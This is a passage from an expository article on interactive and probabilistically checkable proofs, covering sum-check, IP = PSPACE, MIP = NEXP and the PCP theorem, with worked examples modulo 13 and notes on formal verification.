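The result is what Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had named a program checker. In *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund state that a checker must, with high probability, report that the program's answer is correct if the program is right on all inputs, and report that the program is faulty if it is wrong on the given input. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on some others, either report is acceptable, since both are true. Babai notes that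 graph isomorphism had been the only nontrivial example of this kind of checking.

The program that computes determinants by mistake would pass a test for consistency along a line, because its answers on any line fit a low-degree polynomial exactly. But it fails at the first Expand step. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it returns −2, which is 11 modulo 13, the same false value as in the example above. For the two minors it returns 4 and 3, which give 1·4 + 2·3 = 10 instead of 11.

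The check is valid even for a program whose answers depend on earlier questions, because the soundness argument covers every possible prover. If the program is wrong on A, however, the checker reports an error but does not supply the right answer.

Babai describes how to combine the checker with Lipton's procedure to find the permanent of a matrix A. The user first runs the checker on enough random matrices to be confident that the program is wrong on at most a fraction 1/n² of all matrices. The user then runs Lipton's procedure, which computes the permanent of A from the program's answers on n + 1 random matrices. For n = 100, the probability that at least one of these answers is wrong is at most 101/10,000, or about 1%, and repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely. This last stage requires the program's answers to be fixed, which the user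 can ensure by restarting the program before every question.

Lund and colleagues use the same substitution to show that if the permanents of n × n matrices had polynomial-size circuits for every n, the proof could be a single message. The prover would send the verifier the circuit, and the verifier would run the protocol with the circuit in the prover's place. The verifier would not have to trust the circuit, since a faulty one could get a false claim accepted only with small probability. Anyone with a source of random bits could check the message later without the prover's help.

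### Proofs for the whole polynomial hierarchy

By the theorems of Toda and Valiant, a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for permanents of 0-1 matrices can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. In the interactive proof, the verifier runs this algorithm. Whenever the algorithm queries a permanent, the prover states its value and proves it correct by Expand and Shrink. The algorithm makes only polynomially many queries, so the verifier can repeat each proof until the chance of accepting any false answer is small.

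Since the prover establishes a number, the same method can prove both yes and no answers. For example, a prover can show either that a graph has a proper 3-coloring or that it has none. The new protocol therefore showed that IP contains coNP and every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Earlier work in cryptography had shown that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, then any problem with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Combined with the new result, this meant that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has a zero-knowledge proof under the same assumption.

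The method takes polynomial time but can be impractical for a concrete problem. In Babai's fable, Merlin receives the Chicago email and sends Arthur a matrix with 103,680,300 rows and entries between −1 and 3. Its permanent is 2 to the power 43,200,000 times the number of peaceful ways to seat the knights. Merlin offers to prove that the permanent is zero with an error probability of 2 to the power −1000. Using Expand and Shrink as described above, the proof would take more than five quadrillion steps. The version with one polynomial for each matrix size would need about a hundred million rounds, but its first polynomial could have a degree of about ten quadrillion.

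Much of this overhead comes from turning a question about 150 knights into a matrix. Babai writes that it was "immediately clear" that the conversion was unnecessary, because one can rewrite a logical formula directly as a low-degree polynomial.

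## From counting to IP = PSPACE: writing logical formulas as polynomials

Babai and Fortnow turned logical formulas into polynomials directly. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let each variable be its own polynomial. Two rules, which Babai sets out in his essay, then give the polynomial of any formula built from AND and NOT:

- If P is the polynomial of a formula, then 1 − P is the polynomial of its negation.
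- If P and Q are the polynomials of two formulas, then P·Q is the polynomial of their AND.

"x OR y" means the same as "NOT (NOT x AND NOT y)", so the rules for NOT and AND turn it into the polynomial 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. Complexity theorists call this conversion of formulas into polynomials arithmetization.

When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. It also has a value at every other point of the field. Modulo 13, the polynomial for "x OR y" at x = 5 and y = 3 is 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which equals 6. This number has no logical meaning, but the verifier can calculate it, and the proof will depend on such calculations.

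Two formulas with the same meaning can have different polynomials. For example, "x" gives x and "x AND x" gives x², and these differ at every point except 0 and 1. The prover and verifier must therefore start from the same written formula.

The degree is at most the number of times variables occur in the formula, since negation leaves the degree unchanged and a product adds the degrees of its factors. For an AND of m clauses, each an OR of three variables or negated variables, the degree is at most 3m. Arora and Barak keep this polynomial as a product of m short factors, because multiplying it out could produce exponentially many terms. Rao (2023) similarly warns about writing OR as x + y − xy, which contains x and y twice. If they stand for long formulas, each nested OR can double the length. The equivalent expression 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) contains each only once.

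Summing the polynomial over all 2ⁿ assignments of zeros and ones gives the number that satisfy the formula. The prover can make a claim about this sum instead of a permanent. Counting satisfying assignments is also #P-complete, so by Toda's theorem a proof system for such sums covers the whole polynomial hierarchy without Valiant's matrices. A formula for Merlin's seating problem can use one variable for each pair of a knight and a seat, 22,500 in all. A protocol with one round per variable then takes 22,500 rounds, compared with about a hundred million for the matrix.

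### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in n variables modulo a prime p, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover claims that the sum of g over all zero-one inputs is K.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) in one variable. It should be the sum of g(X, b₂, …, bₙ) over all zero-one values of b₂, …, bₙ.
2. The verifier checks that s₁ has degree at most d and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = K. If either check fails, it rejects.
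3. The verifier draws a number r₁ uniformly from the field and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that the sum of g(r₁, b₂, …, bₙ) over the remaining variables is s₁(r₁).
4. They treat the second variable in the same way, then the third, and so on. After n rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier calculates g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result equals sₙ(rₙ).

Each round combines the steps that the permanent protocol calls Expand and Shrink. The sum splits into two halves, one for each value of the first variable, and s₁(0) and s₁(1) are the claimed values of those halves. The random number then merges the two claims into a single claim about a sum with half as many terms.

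An honest prover with a true claim always passes. Now suppose the claim is false, and let h₁ be the polynomial that an honest prover would send. Since h₁(0) + h₁(1) is the true sum and not K, the verifier would reject h₁ immediately. Any other polynomial of degree at most d agrees with h₁ on at most d points of the field, so the next claim is true with probability at most d/p. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the chance that a false claim is ever followed by a true one is at most nd/p. If this never happens, the final claim is false, and the verifier detects this by doing the last calculation itself.

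For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each, the polynomial has degree at most 1,200. The prime p should be larger than 2¹⁰⁰ so that the count modulo p determines the exact count. The sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 100 polynomials with at most 1,201 coefficients each. It accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁵.

### A false count modulo 13

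Three of the four assignments satisfy "x OR y". Modulo 13, the honest prover's first message is the sum of X + y − Xy over y = 0 and y = 1, which is X + (X + 1 − X) = X + 1. Its values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3.

A prover who claims that the sum is 4 could send the constant polynomial 2, since 2 + 2 = 4. This constant agrees with X + 1 only at X = 1. If the verifier draws 5, the prover must then defend the claim that the two-variable polynomial's values at (5, 0) and (5, 1) add up to 2, although they add up to 6.

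The honest second message would be 5 − 4Y. The prover instead sends 5 − 8Y, which passes because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 + (−3) = 2. If the verifier draws 3, the prover's polynomial gives 5 − 24 = −19, which is 7 modulo 13. The verifier computes x + y − xy at (5, 3), gets 6 modulo 13, and rejects.

A prover that lies optimally escapes detection with probability 25/169, or about 15%, just below the bound of 2/13. Replacing 13 with a prime near one billion would reduce the bound to about two in a billion.

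Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) emphasize in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* that the verifier must not skip the degree check. Without it, the prover could send X + 2 − X¹² as its first message. By Fermat's little theorem, X¹² equals 1 modulo 13 for every X except 0, so this message equals the honest X + 1 everywhere except at X = 0, where it gives 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the prover needs. Unless the verifier draws 0, the prover can answer honestly from then on, so the false count would pass with probability at least 12/13.

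### From counting to quantified formulas

To go beyond the polynomial hierarchy, the prover must show that quantified Boolean formulas are true, even when they alternate between "there exists" and "for all" any number of times. In the 1970s, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE.

Their method works by repeated halving. A computer with s bits of memory, including its place in the program, has at most 2ˢ possible states. If it halts, it does so within 2ˢ steps, since otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. The computer gets from state a to state b within 2ᵏ steps if and only if there is a halfway state c such that it gets from a to c, and from c to b, within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each.

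Writing out both halves would double the formula's length at each halving. Stockmeyer and Meyer instead described the shorter computation only once, by writing that there exists a state c such that, for every pair of states (u, v) equal to (a, c) or (c, b), the computer gets from u to v within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. After s halvings, their formula's length is roughly proportional to s².

The obvious way to arithmetize the quantifiers is to replace "there exists x" by the sum P(0) + P(1) and "for all x" by the product P(0)·P(1). None of the numbers are negative, so the final value is zero if the formula is false and positive if it is true.

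For bits x and y, the polynomial x + y − 2xy equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The formula "for all x there exists a y that differs from x" is true. For each x the sum over y is 1, so the product over x is also 1. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there exists a y that differs from every x", which is false. The product over x is now y(1 − y), which is 0 for both values of y, so the sum over y is 0.

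In this example, the product raises the degree in y from 1 to 2. Every "for all" can double the degree in the variables that remain, whereas a "there exists" leaves it unchanged. Fifty "for all" quantifiers can therefore multiply the degree by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Such growth occurs, for example, when we put a "for all" in front of "x OR (y₁ AND … AND y₅₀)" for each of the fifty y's. The product has 2⁵⁰ factors. The factor in which all the y's are 1 equals 1, and every other factor equals x, so the result is x to the power 2⁵⁰ − 1. A general polynomial of this degree has about 10¹⁵ coefficients, which would take 36 years to send at a million per second.

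Babai and Fortnow had not overcome this obstacle. They had shown that certain short lists of polynomial operations compute exactly the functions in #P. The operations are addition, multiplication and the substitution of 0 or 1 for a variable, so summing over both values of a variable takes two substitutions and one addition. Their rules delay multiplications to keep the degree from growing exponentially, as it would under repeated squaring. Handling an unlimited number of "for all" quantifiers requires the repeated multiplication that these rules forbid.

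### Shamir's new variables

Babai estimates that at least a dozen people started working on the problem after the Chicago email, knowing that the first announcement would end the race. Shamir announced his proof on 26 December 1989 and published it at a conference in October 1990. The journal version is *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992).

The enormous power of x in the last example equals x at 0 and 1, the only values the quantifiers use, so a polynomial of much lower degree could replace it. Shamir kept the degree low by rewriting the formula before arithmetizing it.

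After each "for all", he introduced a fresh copy x′ of every variable x that already had a quantifier, together with the condition x′ = x. From there on, the formula uses only the copies, until the next "for all" brings another set. SLMath's *Worksheet A.3* (2021) calls a formula simple if at most one "for all" separates each occurrence of a variable from its quantifier. This formula is not simple:

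there exists x₁ such that for all x₂: (x₁ OR x₂) AND for all x₃: (x₁ OR x₃).

Two "for all" quantifiers separate the last x₁ from "there exists x₁". With a copy, the formula becomes

there exists x₁ such that for all x₂ there exists x₁′: (x₁′ = x₁) AND (x₁′ OR x₂) AND for all x₃: (x₁′ OR x₃).

The meaning is the same, but x₁ now passes only "for all x₂" and x₁′ passes only "for all x₃".

The equality condition has the polynomial xx′ + (1 − x)(1 − x′), which equals 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. Let P(x′) be the polynomial of everything that follows the condition. Summing over x′ = 0 and x′ = 1 gives

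(1 − x)·P(0) + x·P(1).

This polynomial has degree 1 in x, whatever the degree of P. The next "for all" to the left can raise the degree to 2, but the formula then makes a new copy, which returns the degree to 1 before another "for all" can double it again.

A formula with 100 variables, alternating between "there exists" and "for all", needs 2,500 copies. Babai notes that the new formula's length is at most the square of the original length, and that the degrees of the polynomials are at most proportional to the original length, so the degree no longer accumulates fifty doublings.

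### Shen's operator

Alexander Shen noticed that the new variables are unnecessary. Shen (1992), in *IP = PSPACE: Simplified Proof*, a note of three pages, reduces the degree by an operation on the polynomial itself. For a variable x, the operator L replaces P(x) by

(1 − x)·P(0) + x·P(1),

the same expression that Shamir's copies produce. It is the straight line through the values of P at 0 and 1. It turns x² into x, and does the same to the power of x with exponent 2⁵⁰ − 1.

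Rao points out that the verifier cannot trust the prover to make these replacements correctly. Each use of L therefore gets its own round. When the round begins, x already has a random value r from an earlier round, and the prover has claimed that the straight line has the value v at r.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X), which should be P as a polynomial in x, with the current values of the other variables filled in.
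2. The verifier checks that s has low enough degree and that (1 − r)·s(0) + r·s(1) = v.
3. The verifier draws a new random value r′ for x. The new claim is that P has the value s(r′) at r′.

If the claim about the line is false, the prover cannot send the true P, because P(0) and P(1) would give the wrong value for v. It must send another polynomial, which agrees with P at only a few points, and r′ will probably not be one of them. The argument from the sum-check protocol therefore applies here, and also to a "for all" round, with s(0)·s(1) in place of s(0) + s(1).

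Suppose a formula has n variables and all its quantifiers are in front. The prover and verifier apply L to every variable of the arithmetized formula, and again to every remaining variable after each quantifier. This takes n rounds for the quantifiers and n(n + 1)/2 for the applications of L.

In each quantifier round, the polynomial has degree at most 1. In the n operator rounds next to the original formula, the degrees can be higher but add up to at most m. In each of the other n(n − 1)/2 operator rounds, the degree is at most 2. The degrees over all rounds therefore add up to at most n² + m, so the total error is at most (n² + m)/p. For a formula whose 100 variables appear in 1,000 places, there are 5,150 rounds and the error is at most 11,000/p.

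The false formula "there exists a y that differs from every x" is small enough to work through in full. Its true value is 0, but the prover claims it is 1 modulo 13. Since x + y − 2xy already has degree 1 in each variable, one use of L is enough, applied to y after the product over x.

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Random number | Prover's value | True value |
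|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over y | 0 | Y | 0 + 1 = 1 | y = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Operator L on y | Y − Y² | Y² | (1 − 5)·0 + 5·1 = 5 | y = 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Product over x | 3 − 5X | 3 | 3·3 = 9 | x = 4 | 3 | 9 |

All three checks succeed. The verifier then calculates x + y − 2xy at x = 4 and y = 3, which is 7 − 24 = −17, or 9 modulo 13. The prover's last value is 3, so the verifier rejects. The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had drawn 0 in the first round, 0 or 7 in the second, or 0 in the third.

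### A prime that keeps the numbers small

Products can also make the value of the whole formula enormous. If fifty "for all" quantifiers precede "there exists a y such that y OR NOT y", the inner sum is 2 and each "for all" squares it, so the value is 2 to the power 2⁵⁰. Writing this number in binary takes about 10¹⁵ digits.

The prover and verifier avoid such numbers by working modulo a prime p of moderate size. A true formula has a positive value K, but if p divides K, then K is 0 modulo p, just as it would be for a false formula. The prover therefore chooses a prime that does not divide K.

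With n quantifiers, K is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Since every prime factor is at least 2, a positive K has at most 2ⁿ prime factors. Rao looks for a prime p between 2ⁿ and 2¹⁰ⁿ. That range contains far more than 2ⁿ primes, so almost all of them do not divide K. The prover sends such a p together with the remainder of K modulo p, and all the arithmetic then involves numbers of at most about 10n bits.

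The prover gains nothing by choosing the prime p dishonestly. If the formula is false, K is 0, so it is also 0 modulo every prime. The verifier only has to check that p is prime and large enough for the error bound.

Shen's operator also lets the protocol avoid large values. "There exists x" can become 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)), the polynomial for OR, which keeps every value at 0 or 1. This also doubles the degree at each "there exists", but L reduces it again each time. The prover then claims that the value is 1, and any sufficiently large prime works.

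### Why interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE

The other half of the theorem, that every problem in IP belongs to PSPACE, needs no polynomials. In *Notes on Complexity Theory*, Katz (2011) proves it by calculating the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. This probability is at least 2/3 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no, so calculating it gives the answer.

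All possible conversations form a tree. Each node is a conversation up to some point, and its branches are the possible next messages. Suppose first that the verifier reveals all its coin tosses. A finished conversation has the value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The value of any other node is the average over its branches if the verifier speaks next, and the maximum if the prover does, because the best prover chooses the branch with the highest value. The calculation is meant to find the value at the root, which is the probability that the verifier accepts when it talks to the best prover.

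If a conversation consists of 20 messages of 100 bits each, the tree of possible conversations has 2²⁰⁰⁰ endpoints. No computer could store the whole tree, but it can explore one branch at a time, storing only the 2,000 bits of the current conversation and a running total or maximum for each node along it. When it finishes a branch, it can reuse the memory for the next one. The calculation takes exponential time but only polynomial memory.

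Secret coins require more care, because the prover cannot base its choice on coins it has not seen. Slides from a University of Illinois course describe a solution that tracks which sequences of coin tosses fit the conversation so far. The computer can then count sequences instead of averaging. At the end of each conversation, it runs the verifier on every possible sequence and counts those that produce the verifier's messages and make it accept. Working back to the root, it adds the counts over the verifier's possible messages and takes the maximum over the prover's. Dividing the count at the root by the total number of sequences gives the highest probability of acceptance any prover can achieve.

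When the claim in the graph non-isomorphism protocol is false, each message the verifier can send results from equally many coin sequences for either graph. The verifier therefore accepts on half of those sequences, whichever graph the prover names, and the value at the root is 1/2.

### The theorem and its machine-checked parts

The two halves together give Shamir's theorem. **A yes-or-no problem has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time randomized verifier exactly if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory.**

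The construction in *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (Shamir, 1990) also has two properties that the definition of IP does not require: the verifier reveals all its coin tosses, and an honest prover always convinces it of a true claim. Any problem with an interactive proof therefore has one with both properties, even if the original proof used secret coins and sometimes rejected true claims. Babai observes that this shows, without Goldwasser and Sipser's earlier method, that secret coins do not enlarge IP.

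Researchers have checked parts of the argument with proof assistants, which are programs that verify every inference in a formal proof. Garvía Bosshard and her coauthors used one, Isabelle/HOL, to check the sum-check protocol. They derived its error bound from a short list of axioms, including a limit on how many points two different polynomials in one variable can share, then showed that polynomials over a finite field satisfy the axioms. Complexitylib, a library for the proof assistant Lean, contains a complete proof that IP lies inside PSPACE, but its list of main results does not include the converse.

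Language-model agents have also written a formal statement of the full theorem in Lean. It is part of a library that Rammal, Patel and colleagues produced from 26 textbooks (*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026). According to SourcePulse's *atlas-lean by facebookresearch*, 92.7% of the library's declarations have proofs. The definition of IP in the ATLAS documentation limits the number of coins and rounds and, in a stronger version, the length of the verifier's messages, but it does not mention the verifier's running time. A limit on running time is essential, because a verifier with unlimited time could solve problems outside PSPACE without the prover.

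The protocol's error bound applies to the claim about the polynomial, so a separate proof is needed to show that the polynomial expresses the intended claim. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, gives such a proof for a system that uses sum-check to verify changes to a database. Kim notes that if the conversion to polynomials leaves out a necessary condition, the protocol proves a weaker statement than intended with probability one. No choice of random numbers could reveal the omission, because the prover's claim about the polynomial would be true.

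### How much the honest prover must compute

Shamir's theorem limits the verifier's work but not the prover's. For the formula with 100 variables, the honest prover's first message in the sum-check protocol is a polynomial, and each of its values is a sum over 2⁹⁹ assignments. A prover that added a billion billion terms per second would need about 20,000 years to compute one of these values, while the verifier could finish its part of the protocol in well under a second.

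Katz's tree calculation gives an upper limit on the power a prover needs. The polynomial memory used to compute a node's value is also enough to find the prover's best next message. So the prover never needs more than polynomial memory, but it may need exponential time.

For some problems, proving the answer appears to be harder than finding it. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover in the sum-check protocol must count the satisfying assignments of versions of the formula in which arbitrary field elements replace some variables. This is a #P computation, whereas the original problem is only to decide whether the count is zero. Babai in 1990 and Arora and Barak in 2007 listed as an open question whether a weaker prover would suffice.

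Quantified Boolean formulas do not have this gap. Arora and Barak note that the honest prover can compute its replies using only polynomial memory, so a program that decides quantified formulas can supply them. This gives a checker for such programs, like the one for the permanent. But no known polynomial-time algorithm decides quantified Boolean formulas, so a prover that has the right answer may still be unable to compute the messages needed to convince the verifier.

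## Several provers, probabilistically checkable proofs, and cheaper verification

The announcements of December 1989 also brought researchers back to Nisan's original setting, in which the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Avi Wigderson had introduced such proofs in 1988 and shown that two provers can prove anything that more provers can. MIP is the class of problems with such proofs. On 28 December, two days after Shamir's email, Jin-yi Cai announced that several provers can prove the value of a permanent in a single round of questions, and he soon extended this to all of PSPACE. On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund circulated a twenty-page manuscript that settled the full power of such proofs by proving that MIP = NEXP.

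One half of this theorem, that MIP lies inside NEXP, was already known. A prover's strategy is a table that lists its answer to every possible sequence of questions. Such tables are exponentially long, but a NEXP computation has enough time to guess them and then run the verifier on every sequence of coin tosses. The new half was that two provers can establish every yes answer to a NEXP problem.

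Babai and colleagues point out that interactive proofs with several provers were the first efficient proofs for problems that certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm, since P ≠ NEXP is a theorem. No such problem is known to have an efficient proof with one prover, because P might still equal PSPACE.

### Two provers as one fixed table

Lipton's procedure for the permanent works with a program whose answers are fixed. A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, but adding a second prover prevents this.

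Suppose the verifier asks the first prover 100 questions, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the second prover. It rejects if the two answers differ. The second prover sees only this one question, so its strategy amounts to a table with one fixed answer for every possible question. If even one of the first prover's answers differs from that table, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/100. If all its answers match the table, the first prover gains nothing from having seen the earlier questions.

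The verifier can raise a 1% chance of detection by repeating the whole procedure. Provers who cheat in this way go undetected through 2,000 repetitions with probability about two in a billion. The provers can be allowed to talk to each other between repetitions, because the 1% bound holds in each one regardless of what happened before.

The verifier can therefore treat the two provers as one long written proof and look up any entry by sending that entry's address. According to Babai and colleagues, this difference between fixed and adaptive answers accounts for the whole jump from PSPACE to NEXP.

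### An exponentially long assignment as a polynomial

In the NEXP problem, the provers must show that some assignment satisfies a formula with exponentially many clauses, any of which a short program can produce on request. If each variable is labeled with a 100-bit string, there are about 10³⁰ variables, and the provers' table holds a value for each.

The verifier can check any clause by looking up its three variables. Checking random clauses is useless, though, because an assignment might violate only one of more than 10³⁰ clauses. The sum-check protocol can check all the clauses at once, but it needs a polynomial, and a satisfying assignment can be an arbitrary list of zeros and ones.

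The provers therefore extend the assignment to a polynomial M. If the labels had only two bits and A were the assignment, M would be

M(x, y) = A(0,0)·(1 − x)(1 − y) + A(1,0)·x(1 − y) + A(0,1)·(1 − x)y + A(1,1)·xy.

This polynomial is multilinear, meaning it has degree at most 1 in each variable. This step uses a form of interpolation: for any values at the zero-one points, exactly one multilinear polynomial takes those values. The table now holds the value of M at every point of a grid where each coordinate runs from 0 to N − 1, instead of only at zeros and ones.

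The verifier also needs a polynomial for the clauses, which it gets by converting the program that produces them into a logical formula and arithmetizing the formula. This polynomial takes a clause's label and the values of M at the clause's three variables, and equals zero exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. All clauses hold if the squares of the polynomial's values add up to zero. The sum also includes the square of M(b)·(M(b) − 1) for every label b, which is zero only if M(b) is 0 or 1.

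A sum of squares of integers is zero only if every integer is zero, but this can fail in a finite field. For example, 2² + 3² = 13, which is 0 modulo 13. For finite fields, Babai and colleagues instead number the values to be checked 0, 1, 2, …, multiply value number w by tʷ for a random field element t, and add up the products. The sum is a polynomial in t. If any value is nonzero, this polynomial is not identically zero, so it has no more roots than its degree. In a field more than twice as large as the number of values, a random t is a root with probability at most 1/2. The factor tʷ is multilinear in the binary digits of w, so sum-check can verify the sum.

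At the end of sum-check, the verifier must evaluate the polynomial at one random point. To do this, it needs the values of M at three points, which it looks up in the table.

### Testing the table on random lines

The error bound for sum-check assumes that the table contains a low-degree polynomial. Dishonest provers could store anything, and the verifier cannot read more than a tiny part of it. It therefore tests the table before using it:

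1. In every coordinate direction, it picks random lines parallel to the axis. The points of such a line differ in a single coordinate.
2. It looks up the table at several random points of each line.
3. It rejects unless the values on each line fit a polynomial of degree at most 1.

A multilinear polynomial always passes. Suppose the provers should store x + y − 2xy but instead store x² + y − 2xy, which has the same values when x and y are each 0 or 1. On the line y = 3, the entries at x = 1, 2 and 3 are −2, −5 and −6. They change by −3 and then by −1, so they are not linear in x and the verifier rejects. The same happens modulo any prime larger than 3.

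The test cannot detect a table with only a few wrong entries. Babai and colleagues prove that if almost all lines in every direction are almost straight, then some multilinear polynomial agrees with almost the whole table. For example, with 100 variables that each range over a trillion values, a line might count as almost straight if it is straight except at fewer than one point in a billion. If all but one line in a billion in each direction are almost straight, then the table agrees with a multilinear polynomial on all but about 0.006% of its entries.

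Checks on single lines can guarantee this, though not obviously. A prover might fill half the grid from one multilinear polynomial and the other half from another, so that the values along every line inside either half are linear. But lines that cross the boundary combine values from both polynomials, and the values along most of them are far from linear. The proof has to show that every way of patching a table together creates many such lines. It uses a property of the grid itself: from any set containing at most half the points, changing one coordinate at a time leads to a substantial number of points outside the set. An induction then extends the agreement from lines to planes and eventually to the whole grid.

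The test takes polynomial time, but finding one bad line in a billion requires billions of lookups. Mario Szegedy soon devised a more efficient test with a simpler proof.

### Why a nearly correct table is enough

By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different multilinear polynomials in 100 variables agree on at most a fraction 100/N of the grid. A table can therefore be close to only one of them. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that polynomial cannot encode a satisfying assignment, so sum-check is testing a false claim.

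The verifier makes its three final lookups at points whose coordinates it chose at random during sum-check. If 0.006% of the table's entries are wrong, the chance that any of the three lookups returns a wrong one is at most 0.018%. If all three are correct, the verifier gets the same answers as from a perfect table, so the usual error bound applies.

A verifier that needs one particular entry, such as the value of a given variable, cannot rely on this argument, because that entry might be wrong. It can instead use Lipton's method, known as self-correction, to interpolate the value from s + 1 other points on a random line through that entry, if the polynomial has s variables.

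Plain interpolation fails if even one value is wrong, but known error-correction methods can tolerate many wrong values. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) credits Wigderson with noticing that a verifier can recover any value even if 15% of the table is wrong. For a polynomial of degree d, the verifier looks up 3d + 1 points on a random line. More than half the time, at most d of them are wrong, so the correct polynomial fits at least 2d + 1. Any polynomial of degree d that fits that many must agree with the correct one at d + 1 or more points, so the two are the same. Repeating this on several lines and taking the most common result makes an error unlikely.

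### Scaling the construction down to ordinary proofs

Exponentially long proofs are of little practical use, so researchers asked what the same method could do for the written proofs of NP, which have polynomial length. A proof with a million entries needs only 20-bit addresses, and the amount of checking depends mainly on the length of an address.

The multilinear table is too long for this purpose. With 20 variables, the protocol needs at least roughly 20² = 400 values in each direction, which gives a table of at least roughly 400²⁰, or 10⁵², entries. Babai and colleagues shortened it by using fewer variables of higher degree, replacing the zeros and ones with a larger set H of field elements. If H has 1,024 elements, two coordinates can address a million entries. By interpolation, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1,023 in each coordinate takes the given values on H × H. This polynomial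 is a low-degree extension of the original proof. Even with about 410,000 values in each direction, its table has fewer than 200 billion entries.

The new proof also contains tables of the sum-check messages for all the random numbers the verifier might draw, so the verifier can look them up instead of questioning a prover. For any ε > 0, a suitable choice of H turns a proof of length L into one of length about L^(1+ε). A verifier can check it in time polynomial in log L, though the degree of the polynomial grows as ε shrinks. If a proof had one symbol for every particle in the visible universe, log L would still be below 300.

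*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* calls such proofs transparent. Its motivating examples are mathematical proofs too long for one person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and a cheap, reliable computer that monitors a "herd of supercomputers". The statement of the theorem must also be in an error-correcting code, because the verifier does not have time to read all of it and otherwise could not detect a proof of a slightly different theorem.

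### Random bits, queried bits and cliques

Uriel Feige, Goldwasser, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra and Szegedy let the verifier read the whole statement and counted how many coins it tosses and how many bits of the proof it reads. They found that these two numbers determine how hard it is to approximate the size of the largest clique in a graph, the largest set of vertices that are all joined to one another.

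The reduction converts a verifier into a graph. Each vertex stands for one sequence of coin tosses together with answers that would make the verifier accept. An edge joins two vertices unless they assign different values to the same bit of the proof. A written proof that passes for k of the coin sequences gives a clique of k vertices, and every clique gives such a proof. If the claim is true, the largest clique has one vertex for every sequence. If the claim is false, the largest clique is at most half that size. An algorithm that could estimate the clique size to within a factor smaller than 2 would therefore determine whether the claim is true.

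With r coin tosses and q queried bits, the graph has at most 2 to the power r + q vertices. *The PCP Theorem* (Sabharwal, 2004) gives log n coin tosses and log³ n queried bits for the transparent proofs, up to constant factors, so the graph would have about n to the power log² n vertices. Feige and his coauthors needed about log n·log log n of each, which is slightly more coin tosses but far fewer queried bits. This lowers the exponent from about log² n to about log log n, or from about 400 to about 4 when n is around a million. The graph was still slightly larger than polynomial, so they had shown only that approximating cliques is "almost" NP-hard.

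Arora and Safra closed this gap in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (1998; first presented in 1992). They reduced the number of coin tosses and queried bits to a multiple of log n, which makes the graph polynomial in size. Approximating the largest clique to within any constant factor is therefore NP-hard. They also introduced the name "probabilistically checkable proofs", or PCPs.

Their main new method combines two verifiers. The outer verifier uses random coins to select a few places in the proof and a small circuit that decides whether the answers there are acceptable. An inner verifier then checks a short additional proof that the answers satisfy the circuit, so the outer verifier does not need to read them. If each verifier alone reads about log n bits, the combination reads about log log n. The outer proof must store its answers in a suitable code, since the inner verifier also reads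 only a few bits of them.

In *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, Arora, Lund and colleagues reduced the number of queried bits to a constant. They combined verifiers repeatedly until the remaining question was so small that even an exponentially long proof for it was short enough to use. This innermost proof stores linear functions modulo 2. Any two different ones disagree at exactly half of all points, so a check at a random point is effective without a large field.

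By the PCP theorem, **there is a constant q such that every problem in NP has written proofs that a verifier can check by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n and reading only q bits.** If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept with certainty, and if it is false, the verifier rejects every proof with probability at least 1/2. Conversely, every problem with such proofs is in NP, because c·log n coin tosses have only nᶜ possible outcomes and an ordinary algorithm can try them all.

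| Result | Problems | Coin tosses | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP = NEXP, 1990 | NEXP | polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| Transparent proofs, 1991 | NP | log n | log³ n |
| Clique approximation, 1991 | NP | log n·log log n | log n·log log n |
| Arora and Safra, 1992 | NP | log n | log n, then about √(log n) |
| PCP theorem, 1992 | NP | log n | constant |

If one step of an ordinary million-step proof is wrong, checking a single random step has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. With a probabilistically checkable proof, one check exposes a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is and wherever its author tried to hide the error. Twenty independent checks miss a false claim with probability below one in a million.

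The guarantee covers the truth of the claim, not the correctness of the original proof. If a theorem is true but its original proof is faulty, a correct encoded proof still exists, and a string close to that encoding may pass the check. An encoding of the faulty proof is not guaranteed to pass.

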